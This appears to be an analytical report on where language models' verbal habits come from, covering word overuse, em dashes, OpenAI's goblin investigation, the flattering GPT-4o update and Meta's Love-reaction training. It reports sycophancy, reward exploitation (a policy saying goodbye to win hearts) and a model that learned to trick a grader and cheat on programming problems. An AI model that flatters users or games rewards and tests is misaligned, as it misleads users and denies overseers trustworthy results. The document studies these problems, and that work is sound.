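In biomedical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words that had spread in scientific writing without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when it wrote abstracts. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's text, so pretraining data of that kind probably doesn't explain the overuse. The words also didn't seem especially common in any national variety of English, which is evidence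 against the theory that the model picked up "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria.

To test the remaining possibility, the later training stages, Juzek and Ward measured two Llama 2 versions' uncertainty about each next word in human abstracts and in ChatGPT's rewrites. The base model's uncertainty was about the same for both (1.62 and 1.63), while the chat version's was lower for ChatGPT's text (0.89) than for the human text (1.05). Some part of the later training had evidently made ChatGPT's style more predictable to the chat version. But the measure reflects every property of the text, so it can't show that the 21 words were responsible.

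In the 2025 comparison, Llama 3.2 Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists had in the original second halves. Juzek and Ward attribute the increases mainly to learning from human feedback, a term they use for both reinforcement learning and DPO. Llama 3 used DPO, and Instruct also went through supervised fine-tuning and safety training. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of preference-based training, and it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

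To test whether raters would reward the newly frequent words, researchers had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by how many of these words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version scored much higher than the other. They recruited participants from Africa and Southeast Asia because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions for inattention and speed, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them favored the version with more of these words.

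The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they report it as highly significant. Their chi-square test treats the choices as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs. Their regression allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance comes from comparing the average with zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. The standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

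Even if the preference is real, it is small. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds by 2.6 with $\beta = 0.1$, and this is the effect of all the favored words together. A reward model can exaggerate a slight preference, as several did with bold text, but nobody trained one on these choices. The word with the largest increase, "nuanced", also fits poorly. People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The participants may associate the word with AI. In the 2024 study, participants in India disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence and had no clear preference about the other words.

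### Grammar and the choice of each token

Reinhart and colleagues extended the comparison to grammar. They gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including fiction, news, academic writing and transcribed speech, and asked them to write 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' writing with the next 500 words of the original. A program counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled to describe differences between kinds of text.

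The chat models used present participial clauses, as in "She left, closing the door behind her", two to five times as often as people. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives. The two Llama 3 base models were closer to the human rates. A simple classifier could tell base-model text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the chat models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* likewise found that a base model, Llama 3.1, matched human style best overall.

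These results make it unlikely that the noun-heavy style comes from pretraining alone. Reinhart and colleagues attribute it to "instruction tuning", by which they mean the whole process that turns a base model into a chat model. They say they can't be more precise because the companies don't document that process publicly.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of prompting a base model by comparing the models one token at a time. They first had the chat model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

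Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's size were also the base model's first choices. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or parts of refusals. They made up 5–7% of tokens both for Llama 2 Chat, which had been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning. Many of the shifted words were the same in all three models. So a model can acquire this style without any reinforcement learning of its own. However, Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have learned some of its habits by imitating ones that ChatGPT acquired through reinforcement learning.

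The method understates how much the models differ. A base model tends to continue in the same tone once an answer has begun with "Thank you for asking!", and Lin and colleagues did find smaller shifts later in the answers. The ranks also don't show how much probabilities change. Suppose a base model gives a comma a 40% chance and a dash 30%, while the chat model gives the dash 70%. The dash has become more than twice as likely, but the position counts only as marginal.

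### Em dashes

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models pick up the habit from Markdown, which uses dashes to mark lists and divisions. On this account, a model that has learned to structure text with dashes keeps using them in ordinary prose, and later training strengthens or weakens the tendency.

Freeburg had twelve chat models from five companies write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics. In a second condition, the prompt asked for flowing paragraphs without Markdown, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for six of the models.

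| | No restriction | No Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. The rates also vary between experiments. When Freeburg repeated the unrestricted condition, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.75, about half its earlier figure.

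The repeat included a third condition that also prohibited em dashes. GPT-4.1 went from 11.51 without restrictions to 8.20 without Markdown and 3.86 with the explicit ban, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 8.46 to 0.19 and then to zero. Freeburg argues that models keep using dashes when Markdown is banned because dashes are also ordinary punctuation. That fits GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly or entirely stopped using dashes when the prompt banned only Markdown. Differences in how models interpret instructions could explain the results just as well as a habit learned from Markdown.

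The only comparison with a base model used Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and Instruct wrote none in 9,241. If both used dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. Four dashes are also too few to establish the base model's rate, which could plausibly be from 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words. Freeburg concludes that "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) determines how often a model uses dashes, but uses the term for all training after pretraining. In Llama, dashes became rarer after this training, if they changed at all. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base models for GPT-4.1 and Claude, so it is unknown whether later training amplified dashes in those models. Freeburg also concedes that the theory is hard to test, because many dashes can be explained by amplification and few dashes by suppression.

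### Must an unusual habit come from reinforcement learning?

A model with a writing habit that is rare among people may have learned it from kinds of human writing where it is common, or supervised fine-tuning or DPO could have introduced it. People often argue that reinforcement learning must be responsible because the model can't have learned the habit from human text, but the habit's rarity doesn't rule out these other sources.

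*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines a figure of speech that rejects one description in favor of a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia suspects that models learned the figure from promotional web pages and that raters then rewarded it for sounding confident. But the study compares human text only with text from finished Claude models, and Boggia acknowledges that this comparison can't determine the cause.

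It doesn't firmly establish overuse either. In speeches, the models used the figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times ($p = 0.03$). In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times ($p = 0.05$). With seven genres tested, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.007, and Boggia notes that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction.

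The program that finds the figure also introduces errors. In a check of an Italian version, 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the gap in speeches would grow from about twofold to elevenfold, while most of the gap in informal answers would disappear. An auditor should check a detector's accuracy separately on each kind of text it compares.

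In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" through the training stages of five families of open models. It became more frequent from the base model to the fine-tuned model in all five, and rose again after DPO in both families that had a DPO checkpoint. In the public preference data for those two, the construction was 15% and 27% more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. In tests with edited pairs, three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" higher than "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. These findings suggest that preference-based training amplifies the construction, but Peng and colleagues note that the evidence is observational and doesn't prove that any stage caused the rise.

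Ten of the twelve open checkpoints still used the construction less often than people did, while five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. A feature can therefore become more common during training without being overused. Counts also can't show whether a use is appropriate. With Claude's help, Peng and colleagues labeled 307 of the commercial models' uses and judged 53% correct but unnecessary, compared with 33% in a small human sample.

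Two studies followed versions of OLMo through reinforcement learning as well. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 finished models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", then tested how often OLMo's checkpoints gave the most popular answers. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had OLMo checkpoints continue short stories from *The New Yorker* and compared the style of the continuations with that of the original endings.

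| | Source | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "serendipity" when asked for any word | Parikh | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Gives the most popular answer, all prompts | Parikh | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Distance from human style | Li and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | Li and colleagues | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

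"Serendipity" is a clear counterexample to the argument. The word first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and both later stages made it rarer. Comparing only the base and final models would show a rise from 0% to 2%. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the other three measures, though it used verifiable rewards rather than a reward model.

The difference between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model is partly due to a change of prompt. Li and colleagues gave the base model only the beginning of the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction in chat format. Parikh tried to separate a model's preferences from its ability to answer by comparing the probabilities it assigned to a few popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories, the same share as after fine-tuning. Some habits that seem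 to arrive with fine-tuning may therefore already exist in the base model as preferences that don't show in its raw output.

Other habits may well come from preference data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they appear in preference data that all four models' developers probably used. That data is a plausible source, but the study doesn't show which training signal amplified the words. To trace a word to a particular reward, an auditor needs access to the rewards, as OpenAI had when it investigated its models' "goblins".

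## The flattering GPT-4o update: when user approval is the reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two days later, the company had decided to withdraw it. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

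OpenAI repeats its post-training for each update, including both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so comparing the two releases doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### How separate changes added up

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. For this update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably increased the sycophancy further, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

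OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. In this example, 20% of the starting checkpoint's answers are flattering and the KL coefficient is 0.1. The primary reward subtracts 0.4 for flattery, and the thumbs reward adds 0.3. Other new signals halve the weight of the primary reward. The odds formula from the first section gives these results.

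| Reward used in training | Net bonus for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward alone | −0.4 | 0.5% |
| Thumbs reward added | −0.1 | 8% |
| Primary reward halved | −0.2 | 3% |
| Both changes | +0.1 | 40% |

Training with either change alone still makes flattery rarer than in the starting checkpoint, but training with both doubles it. The effects of the two changes on the log-odds add (3 + 2 = 5), so the doubling doesn't require any special interaction between them. An auditor should therefore test the combination as well as each change alone.

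Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy can come from human preferences themselves, so even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would reward whatever flattery users enjoy.

### Why the A/B test was not an independent check

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. It compares models in such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the answers of the winning candidate, known internally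 as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

An A/B test with randomly assigned users can show that a new model raised approval, but not that its answers improved. The new reward trained the model to get approval, so thumbs-up ratings should rise if the training works at all, whether through better answers or flattery. Flattery can also raise users' preference for the model and their daily visits, although these measures differed from the reward.

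For example, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A user who was serious about the cafe might have clicked thumbs-up, preferred this answer to a discouraging one, and come back the next day. The answer would have counted as a success on all three measures. An independent outcome would have to capture whether the advice was sound. Later experiments in this report show that people can approve of more answers without more of them being correct.

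An experiment with 1,500 participants shows how a test could include such an outcome. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave people decision problems and had some participants consult a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But on problems with a correct answer, the people who consulted it were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than those who decided alone.

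Participants also found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when Conlon and Schwardmann prompted it to be more sycophantic. The researchers suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, a reward based on approval would increase flattery only up to the level users like best, though that level could still be too high for their own good.

The clearest warning before the release came from people who had spent time talking to the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going, and that, according to three employees, the team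 had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem, but in both, favorable user data outweighed their objections.

### How far the cause is established

OpenAI didn't publish how often either version flattered users, how large the A/B test's effects were, or an ablation that repeated the training with one change left out. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so no one can tell from it which ones mattered. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". It also reports that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

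OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as something OpenAI already used to shape its models, so it is unclear how much of the thumbs reward was new. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem solely to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. These explanations are compatible, but they all come from inside the company, and none includes a measurement that outsiders can check.

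Even an ablation might not have identified a single cause. In the invented example, removing the thumbs reward alone would cut flattery from 40% to 3%, and restoring the primary reward's full weight alone would cut it to 8%. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could mistake the factor tested for the sole cause.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the episode as reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish the reward scores or an independent measure of the outcome that could confirm it.

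The choice of "before" model also matters. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include GG. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An audit that compared HH only with GG would have missed any flattery that GG had already added.

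### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

Meta published a much more controlled test of user approval as a reward, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 receives one. The researchers chose it partly because new users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This association was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up ratings.

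A reward model learned from a million answers to predict whether an answer would receive a Love reaction. Given one answer that had received the reaction and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with answer length.

They then trained three policies from the same instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a KL penalty. All three policies weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and only the weight on the Love reward varied. The baseline had also been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding the Love reward.

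| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions, change from baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answer length, change from baseline | | +1% | −2% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The gains in reactions come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per policy. The larger gain, 28%, is an increase from about 1,000 reactions per million answers to 1,280. Han and colleagues assigned users to policies at random, but their significance test doesn't account for one person sending many prompts, so the true uncertainty is greater than they report. This matters little for the 28% gain, which has a published interval of about 19% to 37%. It matters more for the 9.7% gain, because the published interval is about 1%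 to 19% and a wider one could include zero.

Length barely changed, so the extra reactions can't be due to longer answers. The clearest change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though the paper doesn't give a count. A sentiment classifier also rated the answers as more positive. Reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

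Some of the change was reward exploitation. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive policy learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model said goodbye each time.

These goodbyes explain little of the gain by themselves. If answers with "bye" receive twice the usual number of reactions, adding "bye" to another 2.1% of answers would raise total reactions by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or less obvious ways of closing a conversation.

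Han and colleagues report visible exploitation in the aggressive policy but not in the moderate one, where they saw no repetitive farewells. However, the moderate policy's use of "bye" had already risen about three-fifths as much as the aggressive policy's, and both policies asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Counting can reveal a habit before it becomes obvious to someone reading a few conversations.

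The Love reward also seems to have displaced other goals. Although the helpfulness weight stayed at 0.7, its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% in the aggressive policy. The average helpfulness score fell by 0.25, so on the Bradley–Terry scale the baseline's answer would win about 56% of comparisons. OpenAI described a similar weakening of the primary reward.

The study shows that rewarding approval can change a model's personality, but how it changes depends on when people express approval. Meta's policies became too likely to end conversations, whereas OpenAI's testers found HH too likely to continue them. The study didn't measure sycophancy, and a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user.

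### What each team could detect before release

Meta could have found most of these problems without an A/B test. The link between "bye" and hearts was visible in the training data before any policy learned from it. Meta could have measured length, sentiment, goodbyes and follow-up questions from samples of the policies' answers, and the helpfulness scores showed that the extra reactions came with less helpful answers.

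For ten earlier models, none trained directly to win Love reactions, the average predicted Love score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the score as a check before release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those other checks are essential, because the score ranked the aggressive policy highest and so would not have revealed a problem with it. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

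OpenAI had its testers' objections, samples of the new model's answers, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It could have checked whether the reward based on those ratings favored flattery by scoring pairs of answers edited to differ in flattery, or measured flattery in the old and new models' answers. But its release checks didn't include a sycophancy evaluation, even though its guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022.

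### Release checks and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included the promised measurements. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The card gives no score for HH, the April version, so it can't show how much HH had changed.

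OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the evaluation used the same scoring method, it has a similar weakness to the A/B test, because the model may have learned to satisfy the scorer without becoming more candid. The card doesn't establish that the methods were different.

Outside tests support some improvement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o in ChatGPT and was less sycophantic, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much negative behavior through the API, the interface for software developers, as in ChatGPT. GPT-5's API results also reversed between tests in August and October 2025. An auditor should therefore test both versions through the same interface and at about the same time.

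A single score can also miss part of the problem. *Syco-bench* tests whether a model takes the user's side in an argument, adopts the user's position, favors ideas attributed to the user, and goes along with delusions. Models' scores on these four tests are only weakly related. OpenAI later broadened its own checks, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot.

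A lower sycophancy score may also mean that a model has become stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it with how often they did so when a source described as reliable endorsed it. The two rates rose and fell together, both across models and across attempts to reduce sycophancy. A release check should therefore include cases where the user is right and the model should change its answer.

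## OpenAI's goblins: tracing a verbal habit to one reward signal

A year after the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI investigated a far less harmful habit, its models' frequent use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. It compares individual reward signals, which the company's account of the GPT-4o update does not.

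### From a complaint to one personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

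These figures compare two released models, so they mix the effects of every training stage with any change in what users asked. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise could be from 4 uses per million answers to 11, or from 400 to 1,100. The company didn't find the level alarming at the time.

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports that goblins and gremlins appeared in its author's chats from the time of GPT-4o, and that Tumblr users had long called themselves both. One person's chat history can't establish how common the habit was, but an early start would fit the odds formula from the first section, in which a reward multiplies the odds of something the model already writes.

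Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt called the model an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to enjoy the world's strangeness. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions.

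If the average number of mentions per response is $m$, the rates in the two groups are

$$\text{Nerdy: } \frac{0.667\,m}{0.025} \approx 26.7\,m \qquad \text{all others: } \frac{0.333\,m}{0.975} \approx 0.342\,m$$

The first is about 78 times the second. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That makes slang alone an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still come from the system prompt, training under that prompt, or the users. People who choose a nerdy personality may well ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are on topic. An auditor could rule out the users as the cause by giving the model the same messages with and without the Nerdy prompt.

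### Comparing the rewards on the same task

OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow personality instructions had made it use "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI collected outputs that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It then compared how the reward signals scored outputs containing either word with how they scored outputs for the same task that contained neither.

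Suppose the policy wrote eight explanations of recursion, two of which mention a goblin. The Nerdy reward gives those two an average of 0.8 and the other six an average of 0.6, an uplift of 0.2. A correctness reward gives both groups an average of 0.9, so its uplift is zero. Averaging the uplifts over many tasks gives one number for each reward in each dataset. Comparing outputs within the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story might produce both more goblins and higher scores than a request for a tax calculation.

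OpenAI reported that the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, with positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That percentage shows how often the reward favored the creature words, but not how strongly. OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the results for the other rewards. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. A reward with no preference would show a positive uplift in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. If the audit covered ten such rewards, the chance of at least one reaching that result would be about one in eight. With several hundred datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

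Outputs for the same task can also differ in more than one word. An answer with a goblin in it probably contains more jokes and livelier comparisons, which the Nerdy reward was meant to favor. The word may have spread because it appeared in these playful answers, even if the word itself did not raise the reward.

The repair depends on whether the reward favored creature words or playfulness in general. If it favored playfulness, a model that can't write "goblin" may use another marker of playfulness instead, as the blogger andreea predicts in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*. An auditor could tell which by scoring three versions of each answer. For a question about a crash, the creature version might blame a goblin in the settings file, the playful version without a creature might say the settings file got out of bed on the wrong side, and the plain version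 might say a setting is wrong. If the Nerdy reward scores these 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0, playfulness accounts for 0.6 of the bonus and the creature for 0.2. OpenAI reports no such comparison.

### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins in ordinary conversations. To find out whether the style was transferring, the company tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt rose from 1% of answers to 3%, mentions without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06%.

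This comparison follows one model through training, so it is better evidence about training than the comparison of releases. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the Nerdy reward, because another reward or a change in the training data could have raised both rates together. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Some commentary is less cautious. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong post, states that "The reward leaked."

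Because both rates grew by about the same factor, the ratio between them barely changed. OpenAI doesn't discuss this, but if the training samples resembled ordinary use, the training it tracked can't have created the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and other responses. In that case, the gap must come from the prompt, the users or earlier training, though the reward may still explain why goblins became more common everywhere.

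Experiments on smaller models show that a habit trained under one prompt can spread to others, but doesn't always. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward, to train small chat models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins. Each training run used a different system prompt. When that prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared almost only under that line. Goblin mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common with it than with the other prompts, on average.

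Earlier training changed this. The table shows how often answers mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of training prompt.

| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the training prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the training prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

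Most of the spread in the last row was present after the first round, but the second round added more than 20 points under prompts it never used. Zhao and colleagues propose that a default persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt. On this account, training that changes the default affects many prompts, while training under a prompt far from the default tends to affect few others. In their tests, the further a prompt was from the default in the model's activations, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

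They also ran a reinforcement learning experiment on cheating rather than style. They trained a model on programming problems under a programmer prompt, with a grader that the model could trick. After training, it cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat. A reward applied under one prompt can therefore change behavior under another, but the programmer prompt may be much closer to the default than the nerdy mentor prompt is.

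### The feedback loop

OpenAI proposes that the habit grew because models learned from earlier models' answers. The evidence is stronger for the early steps of this loop than for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to do this | How it computed the reward |
| Some rewarded answers contain the creature words | Same-task comparison | Whether the words themselves earned anything |
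| The words become more common in the policy's training answers | Mention rates tracked during training | Whether the Nerdy reward caused the rise |
| Developers reuse such answers for supervised fine-tuning | Many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | What share of them a model wrote |
| The next model uses the words more readily | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 | Whether the reused answers caused this |

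A small calculation shows why the fourth step could matter so much. Suppose that reinforcement learning multiplies the rate of a rare word by $g$ in each generation, and that a share $f$ of the fine-tuning data comes from the previous model. The rest has the word at its original rate, $p_0$. If each model begins reinforcement learning with the word at the rate in its fine-tuning data, the rate after generation $n+1$ is

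$$p_{n+1} = g\left[(1-f)\,p_0 + f\,p_n\right]$$

With $g = 3$ and no reuse, every generation ends at three times the original rate. If a fifth of the data comes from the previous model, the rate climbs to 3, 4.2 and then 4.9 times the original over the first three generations, and eventually levels off at 6 times. If two-fifths of the data does, $gf$ is greater than 1, and the rate keeps growing until the word is no longer rare.

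By the same formula, the habit could continue after the reward ends. If a fifth of the data is reused and the rate has reached its plateau of 6, removing the reward makes $g = 1$, but the next model still uses the word at twice the original rate. Filtering the fine-tuning data would remove this excess.

The loop is consistent with the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. If answers with goblins in them are reused in fine-tuning data for ordinary conversations, they train the default persona, and the habit spread widely in the experiments when the default persona was trained. But OpenAI hasn't published which prompts it paired with those answers.

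### What the fixes tested

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This drop doesn't test whether the reward caused the habit, because retiring the personality removed its system prompt but left the trained model unchanged. If former Nerdy users' conversations had become like everyone else's, mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any retraining, based on the figures above.

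GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't fully explain the habit. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The increase could come from the reward, from reused answers or from both.

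For future models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. For GPT-5.5, it had only a stopgap in Codex's system instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that these instructions told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant. OpenAI published no mention rates for a model trained after the fixes. Such rates would show whether the fixes worked, but not which one was needed, because OpenAI made both changes to training together.

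### Checks by outsiders

Arena has some independent evidence, because its users talk to the models without OpenAI's anti-goblin instruction. It plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and said the plot confirmed the habit. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* describes a user who searched his chat logs and found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had written "goblin" several times in a day.

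*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to reproduce the habit directly by asking five GPT models short questions, ten times each, but failed. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked to name a creature beginning with G. When asked for a favorite word that begins with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. The author took these results as evidence against the idea that the habit came from human feedback training.

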